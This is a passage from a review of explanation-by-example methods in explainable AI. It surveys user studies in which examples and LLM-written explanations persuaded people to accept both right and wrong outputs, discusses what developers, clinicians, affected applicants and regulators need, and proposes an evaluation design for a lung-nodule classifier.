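The differences for wrong labels are statistically significant but small, and people still firmly disagreed with those labels. The differences may not mean that the examples persuaded anyone the labels were right. Ford and colleagues suggest that people rated errors like the misread handwritten 6 more leniently because the examples showed the network working consistently from bad labels. A participant who reasoned this way had learned something true about the network and may have raised their rating because the error was understandable.

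The number of errors people saw had a larger effect. In the first experiment, the average rating of a wrong label was 1.23 when 3% of the labels were wrong and 1.99 when 60% were. People became more lenient towards each error as errors became more common, although their trust in the network fell. The examples had no significant effect on trust or satisfaction in either experiment, so the questionnaires measuring these would not have shown that the examples influenced how people saw the errors.

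Almost everyone can read handwritten digits, which limits how far an example can mislead them about a digit. Examples can more easily mislead people who can't check the answer themselves.

### Supporting evidence for every error

Label filtering makes the problem worse because it supplies evidence for every output, including errors. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, call it common practice to show only examples of the predicted class. They tested this on 33 non-experts, who judged whether a classifier had correctly named the species of a bird. Each photograph appeared beside five training images of the predicted species. Participants accepted 91% of the correct labels, but also 78% of the wrong ones.

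Evidence doesn't have to mislead people in this way. In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations picked out relevant passages and described how they contributed to the system's verdict. People who read these explanations relied on wrong advice no more than people who had none, perhaps because focusing on the evidence made inconsistencies easier to spot. But *Show me the evidence* also warns that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive. A label filter cherry-picks automatically, even if its developer only wanted to show relevant cases.

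### Arguments for and against an answer

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measures how often people switched answers when an AI system disagreed with them. People without experience of AI who read text explanations switched 76.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. The explanations were convincing but barely helped these readers tell good suggestions from bad ones.

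In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict people's incomes and students' results, and write explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The 320 participants saw a prediction either alone or with one style of explanation. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often. Neither the presence of an explanation nor its style significantly changed how many correct decisions people made (p = 0.44).

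An obvious remedy is to present both sides. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but would rarely be able to solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. One of the five groups of 25 people saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw a different kind of explanation: the model's full written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

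| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap, in points | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | **83.0%** |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | **46.9%** | 20.8 | 72.4% |
| Full reasoning | **75.0%** | 54.0% | **21.0** | 56.5% |

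Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation truly helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and that the others mainly persuaded. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The gap between how often people accepted right answers and wrong ones grew with every type of explanation, and it grew as much with the full reasoning as with the two-sided arguments. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points.

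Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The group without explanations did worst on this measure too, at 47.3%. The two-sided group did best, at 40.9%, and the other three were between 41.9% and 43.9%.

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they were given the two-sided explanation. This would matter most where accepting an error has serious consequences. But each acceptance rate in the table comes from only about 100 judgments, so the seven-point difference from the group without explanations could easily be due to chance.

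The helpfulness ratings give another reason not to judge explanations by how people feel about them. The one-sided argument was the explanation that participants most often said had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. But a different language model had written that argument afterwards, without any access to how the first model had worked. Participants also accepted the most wrong answers when they were shown this argument.

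### Would examples from a rival class help?

For a classifier, an example from another likely class plays the role of an argument against the answer. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues tested such examples in their bird study. Another 27 people saw five training images, one from each of the five species the classifier ranked most probable. When it misclassified an elegant tern as a Caspian tern, for example, people could compare the photograph with images of both species.

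| | Predicted species only | Five most probable species |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | **91.0%** | 79.8% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 77.7% | **50.7%** |
| Gap, in points | 13.3 | **29.1** |

Rival examples more than doubled the gap and raised the share of correct judgments from 54.6% to 64.6%, but people also rejected more of the right labels. These results support showing people the other side much more strongly than the exam study does, although nobody judged the birds without examples.

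That drawback could outweigh the benefit in practice. About half the labels in the test were wrong, whereas the classifier is normally right 88.6% of the time. If people accepted right and wrong labels at the same rates as in the test, then at that normal accuracy they would judge about 83% of labels correctly with examples of the predicted species and only 76% with rival examples. Accepting every label would do better than either, at 88.6%. By the formula in the worked example, rival examples would lead to more good decisions only if the classifier were right less than about 71% of the time. At its actual accuracy, they would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong label were more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one, which is unlikely for someone naming garden birds but quite possible for a doctor. People might also become less suspicious if they rarely met an error, which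 would change these figures.

Showing people a case where the opposite advice was correct doesn't always make them more careful. The examples in the insulin experiment included such a case, yet people followed the program's advice more often. The case may have made the current advice look well founded by showing when it would change. Examples of both outcomes are more likely to expose an error if the user can compare how closely each one matches the current case. For instance, a bank could show its loan officer the refused customer and the approved customer most similar to the applicant. If the applicant were more like the approved customer, the officer would have a reason to question a refusal.

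## What different stakeholders need, and how to test for it

A loan officer compares an applicant with one refused and one approved customer to decide whether to overrule the model. A developer might read those customers' files to check whether either is mislabeled, and the applicant might read them for grounds to complain. An example that helps one of these people can be useless to the others, so an evaluation has to start by choosing one stakeholder and one task.

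### Developers: finding faulty data

A good example for a developer points to something in the training data that they can fix. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) asked what people would want from training data attribution. The researchers first interviewed six developers and four users of machine learning systems, none of whom had heard of the method. Two users who worked with chatbots in human resources had little interest in training data, and a user in health care was interested but too busy to look into it. The developers spent much of their time on data and blamed many of their models' faults on data problems, including wrong labels, missing entries and measurements in the wrong unit.

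Nguyen and colleagues concluded that developers are the main audience for training data attribution. This is plausible, but four users are too few to show that other users wouldn't want it.

The next stage was a survey of 31 people who had built models. They imagined working on an app that recognises birds and another that scores credit applications. Each app had made a mistake, and a mock-up of a debugging tool listed the relevant training cases. Participants adjusted the tool until its information seemed most useful. They could define relevance by the effect of removing a case, changing its label or giving it ten times the weight. They also chose how to measure the effect and how many cases to see, from one to ten.

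| | Leave-one-out attribution | What developers chose or asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases | One | Ten in 64% of choices, one in none |
| Change to the data | Removal | Extra weight 39%, removal 38%, new label 23% |
| Measure of the effect | Loss | Loss 48%, probability of the correct class 26%, probability of the predicted class 26% |
| Errors to explain | One | Sometimes a group of similar errors |
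| Effect on the model's other outputs | Not computed | Should be small |

Only the preference for ten cases was statistically significant. Participants said that a group of cases gave them a better overview and let them check their guess about what had gone wrong. That guess also determined which change to the data interested them. Someone who suspects a wrong label wants to know what would happen without that case, while someone who thinks the data contains too few terns wants to know what would happen with more. Developers therefore need a tool that adapts to their guess and gives scores stable enough to act on.

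Influence functions were designed to estimate how removing a single case changes the loss, but nobody chose that combination. Listing the ten cases with the highest individual scores only partly solves this, because the list can miss near-duplicates.

The survey measured developers' preferences, not whether the explanations helped them. Some participants tried every setting and submitted the one that improved the model most. Changing ten cases usually affects a model more than changing one, so this may have inflated the preference for ten. A direct test would be to plant wrong labels in the training data and count how many of them developers find in an hour. The test should include a group that sees only a list of the training cases the model predicts worst, since such a list often reveals wrong labels without any attribution.

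### Professionals: deciding whether to overrule the model

Doctors and loan officers need examples that help them tell right outputs from wrong ones. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes clinicians who watch videos of infants to assess the risk of cerebral palsy. The clinicians wanted to compare the output of an AI system for this task with their own assessment, for example by rewatching the parts of a video that the system linked to a higher risk. The system's developers had assumed that they would want technical explanations of how it worked. One clinician pointed out that she would be accountable for the final decision.

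Similar past cases can support this kind of checking. *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that searches for past scans resembling the one on the screen. Each of 36 radiologists diagnosed eight patients, four with the tool and four without, and could use websites and other references throughout. They were right 63% of the time without the tool and 74% with it (p = 0.049), and took about as long either way. A smaller study of trainees reading lung scans, *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, also reports that accuracy rose, from 36% to 54%, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.302).

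The past cases in these studies were evidence about the patient, not explanations of a model's diagnosis, so the radiologists had no model diagnosis to overrule. *Mind the gap*, a review of image retrieval in radiology, warns that even the most similar case can mislead if nobody has confirmed its diagnosis. But confirmation isn't a complete safeguard. All the past cases in the eye study had confirmed diagnoses, yet for three of the 48 patients, accuracy fell from 67% without the tool to zero with it.

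Examples can make a model's diagnostic errors more convincing. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) showed six radiologists 36 lung nodules (small growths that may be cancerous), half of which the model had misjudged. For a third of the nodules, the radiologists saw only the model's rating of how likely the nodule was to be malignant. For another third, they also saw scores for features such as roundness and edge sharpness. For the rest, they saw the scores and an example image for each feature.

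The radiologists did best with scores and images when the model was right, but worse than without explanations when it was wrong. Scores alone made little difference when the model was wrong, which suggests that the images lowered the radiologists' performance. Three of the six radiologists still said the images had helped them judge malignancy. The study was small, and the radiologists saw a single flat slice instead of the full scan they normally use. Gallée and colleagues suggest that the single slice may have made them less sure of themselves and easier to influence.

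An average can also hide large differences between professionals. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images. They first worked alone, then with a model's estimates, and finally with examples as well. The examples were parts of training images that the model had matched to parts of the new image.

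| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With the estimate and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | **14.3** |
| Confidence in own estimate, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | **3.39** |

The improvement from adding examples could easily be chance (p = 0.6). Individual changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse, and four of the ten clinicians did worse. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would benefit, but the clinicians who later called the examples helpful tended to be those who had improved. Because the examples always came last, practice may explain part of the improvement and part of the small rise in confidence.

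The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its estimates. Clinicians normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye, and some found the examples confusing. One complained that the highlighted areas were often unrelated to the test image.

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, to compare four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts from admission notes whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. One kind showed the three most similar past patients. More clinicians said this kind increased their trust than said the same of highlighted words, but it was their least preferred option for real clinical use. Their favourite was a list of reasons written by a language model.

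This trust may simply come from the program retrieving only patients whose outcome matched the prediction. About 10% of the patients in the training data had died. When the model predicted death, clinicians saw three similar patients who had died and none who had survived. Hou and Wang also screened out explanations with obvious mistakes, so their results show how clinicians react to examples under favorable conditions. They didn't measure whether clinicians could spot wrong predictions.

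### Affected people: contesting a decision

Someone refused a bank loan needs an example that shows either what to change or what went wrong. A counterfactual case can show what to change. To show what went wrong, the example must be a customer with nearly the same recorded facts but a different outcome. A label filter excludes such customers, because a refused applicant would see only other refused customers.

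If the applicant finds an approved customer just like her, the bank might reply that the two differ in some fact it never recorded. Dodge makes a related point about the insurance customer Claire, whose file leaves out things that could affect her risk, such as how much she drinks. Two people with similar records can therefore be very different. An unrecorded fact could explain why bank staff once approved the other customer, but it can't explain the model's output, because that fact was never an input to the model.

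In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) studied what people without technical knowledge think of different forms of explanation. They interviewed 32 people around Vancouver about four imaginary uses of AI: pricing their house, estimating their risk of diabetes, judging a self-driving car and learning to recognise birds. Participants sorted printed cards, each showing one form of explanation, by how useful the explanation would be.

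Most participants understood similar examples at once and used them to check the AI's decision. But some got confused when the examples had different predictions. One said the bird cards offered too many choices. Another called examples in the diabetes task "not important to me" because using them meant reading other people's records. Most participants also mistook typical examples for similar ones, so they didn't notice that a typical case could reveal bias. For instance, if the typical patient is a 60-year-old man, a young woman has reason to doubt that the model works well for her.

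A label filter would remove the confusion, but it would also keep people from learning that their case was borderline. It would be better to explain the disagreement, for example by stating that the bank approved nine of the 20 most similar applicants. Participants asked for a table that would let them compare cases feature by feature.

Similar examples also affected people emotionally. One participant said that reading about a similar person with diabetes affected them "in the gut" and made the prediction seem more believable. This could be useful if the prediction is right, but it would discourage people from questioning a wrong one. Jin and colleagues filled in the cards by hand, so the study shows how people react to each form of explanation but not whether real examples would help them.

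A test for this group could give people a set of refusals, some caused by a planted mistake, such as an income entered with a missing zero. Researchers would count how many of the mistaken refusals people challenge for the right reason. They would also count challenges to sound refusals, because an explanation that led people to challenge every refusal would otherwise get a perfect score.

### Regulators and deployers: judging fitness for use

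A regulator has to judge a whole system, and a few examples are weak evidence for that. Dodge compares the problem to the burden of proof in law. A few good or bad decisions don't prove whether a model is fit for its purpose. Even a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time will get about ten of 10,000 loan applications wrong. A refused applicant has an easier task, since one comparable customer may be enough to justify a second look at her file.

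Regulators can use examples to decide what to investigate, but they need test results to decide whether to approve a system. Under the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system are expected to be able to interpret its output correctly. Nicolson and colleagues object that this assumes explanations will help, when some clinicians in their study did worse with explanations. Regulators could therefore ask how many users did worse, as well as how average performance changed.

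Few developers of new methods could supply such evidence. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 101 papers on prototypes in medical imaging. Only 26 of them present methods that explain their outputs with cases or parts of images, and only four of those 26 test whether the explanations are faithful. The survey selected papers largely for their new methods, so products already in hospitals may have better evidence.

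A deployer, such as a hospital manager, also needs test results but has to consider time and staff as well. Examples didn't significantly slow down the clinicians who estimated fetal age. But the clinicians' average comfort with using such algorithms in their own practice fell from 4.3 out of 5 before the study to 3.5 after it. A manager who buys a system because its examples look reassuring could be disappointed by how staff respond.

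### Data that readers can't see or can't interpret

Explanations by example need training data that the program can still access and is allowed to show the reader. Dodge notes that either condition can fail. A language model may have learned from too much text to search easily. Personal records may be too sensitive to show even with the names removed, because a combination of details such as birth date, sex and region can identify someone.

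A bank could show only customers who have given permission, but it would often have to substitute less similar customers for the nearest ones. If one customer in ten agreed, and agreement had nothing to do with their finances, the three nearest customers would all be available in only 1 of every 1,000 cases. The bank could instead report totals, such as how many similar applicants it refused, although totals for very small groups might still identify someone. The bank's developers may be allowed to see the full files, which is another reason to test explanations for developers and applicants separately.

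Some data is available but hard to read. One clinician in Hou and Wang's study wanted fewer abbreviations in the notes of similar patients, and another suggested that more consistent wording would help the program find better matches. Several clinicians liked that the program highlighted medical terms two patients had in common. However, a separate tool had picked out those terms, so a highlighted match may not have affected the prediction.

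People may also find an explanation convincing because they can't interpret it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues this about the explanations that language models write for their own answers. A lay reader may be impressed by medical terms in a passage where a doctor would see faulty reasoning. The paper concludes that researchers should take account of people's expertise when asking them how plausible an explanation is.

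The argument also applies to explanations by example. Anyone can see that two lung scans look alike, but only a radiologist can judge whether the resemblance matters. If 90 lay people gave an explanation 5 out of 5 and ten radiologists gave it 2, the average would be 4.7, which would mislead a hospital choosing software for its radiologists. Herrewijnen and colleagues also want researchers to measure whether explanations help people take effective action, and add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

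### A proposed evaluation for lung scans

The following design is a proposal that combines parts of the studies described so far. A hospital has a model that labels lung nodules as benign or malignant, and is considering whether to show its radiologists three past cases beside each output. This setting suits a test because biopsies and later scans can establish the right answer, whereas a bank rarely finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

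The hospital first states the decision that the examples should improve, which is whether to accept the model's label. It also decides how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy before it sees the results, because afterwards it could choose a weighting that favoured the system it wanted to buy.

The team then uses a self-consistency check to catch coding mistakes. The examples should match the predicted label more often than random training cases would, but passing this check does not count in the method's favor. The team also confirms that the past cases have reliable diagnoses, that radiologists can read them, and that the hospital is allowed to show them.

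Radiologists then judge nodules with the method's examples and with each of the three alternatives in the table. In all four conditions they see the trained model's label and examples only from the predicted class, so the conditions differ only in how the program chose the examples.

| Alternative to the method's examples | What the comparison rules out if radiologists do better with the method's examples |
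|---|---|
| No examples | The examples make no difference |
| Three random cases of the predicted class | Any reminder of what such nodules look like would have helped as much |
| Three cases ranked by the same metric, using a copy of the model with random weights | The benefit comes from a resemblance that even an untrained network would pick up |

Four conditions have 24 possible orders, so each of 24 radiologists can work through them in a different order. Each radiologist assesses a block of 20 nodules under each condition. The first block contains the same 20 nodules for everyone, the second block another 20, and so on. Six radiologists therefore see each set under each condition. This avoids the problem in the fetal age study, where the effect of examples could not be separated from the effect of practice.

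Half the nodules in each block should be ones the model got wrong. The model in Gallée and colleagues' study was right 93% of the time, and at that rate 20 ordinary nodules would include only one or two errors. The errors should be real, in roughly the mix the model makes, because the experiment with dog photographs showed that altered images can reverse a result. Finding 60 such errors, enough for the four blocks and the prediction tests described below, would take about 860 nodules with known diagnoses that weren't in the model's training data.

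The main result is how often radiologists accept the model's outputs when they are right and when they are wrong. Each radiologist first records a diagnosis without the model, as in the fetal age study, so that the team can tell whether the radiologist already agreed with the model or changed their mind. The design gives 240 judgments of right outputs and 240 of wrong ones per condition. If these judgments are treated as independent, the study would reliably detect only differences of about 13 percentage points or more between two conditions. Detecting smaller differences would require more radiologists, perhaps from several hospitals.

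Half the outputs in the test are wrong, so the team has to adjust the results to the model's normal accuracy. Suppose examples raise the share of right outputs that radiologists accept from 85% to 95%, and the share of wrong ones from 50% to 65%. Among 1,000 ordinary nodules, radiologists would accept 93 more right outputs and about ten more wrong ones. The examples would be worthwhile unless accepting a wrong output was more than about nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. A missed cancer might well be that much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so the team should count the two separately. It should also watch for changes once the system is in use and errors are rarer.

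After each block, the radiologists predict the model's label for ten new nodules without seeing any examples. The model is wrong on half of these too, so they can't reliably predict its labels from the right diagnosis alone. What radiologists learn in one block may help them in the next. Varying the order spreads this effect evenly, but the first block gives the cleanest comparison.

The radiologists fill in the satisfaction questionnaire at the end of each block, before they learn how well they did. Learning their results may have swayed people's ratings in the pension experiment. The team reports the ratings of junior and senior radiologists separately.

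The measures may well disagree. If satisfaction rises but radiologists accept the same proportions of right and wrong outputs as before, the hospital has no reason to think the examples improve decisions. If they accept more of both, the examples are persuasive, and the weights chosen at the start determine whether accepting more right outputs is worth accepting more wrong ones. If decisions improve but satisfaction falls, the team should make the examples easier to read and test them again.

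Radiologists' decisions may also improve while their predictions of the model's labels don't. The hospital could then adopt the examples as an aid to diagnosis, but it shouldn't claim that they help radiologists understand the model. If random cases of the predicted class help just as much, a small atlas of typical nodules would be cheaper and would reveal fewer patients' data. If examples from the model with random weights help just as much, the benefit isn't evidence that the examples reflect what the model learned. A developer who needed to know whether they do would have to run a retraining test.

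Finally, some radiologists may do worse even if the average improves. Judging by the fetal age study, the hospital probably can't identify them in advance. It could let radiologists hide the examples, since the clinicians in that study seemed to know afterwards whether the examples had helped them. But three of the six radiologists who judged lung nodules called the example images helpful, even though the group did worse with those images when the model was wrong. The hospital should also check each radiologist's decisions against confirmed diagnoses after a few months.
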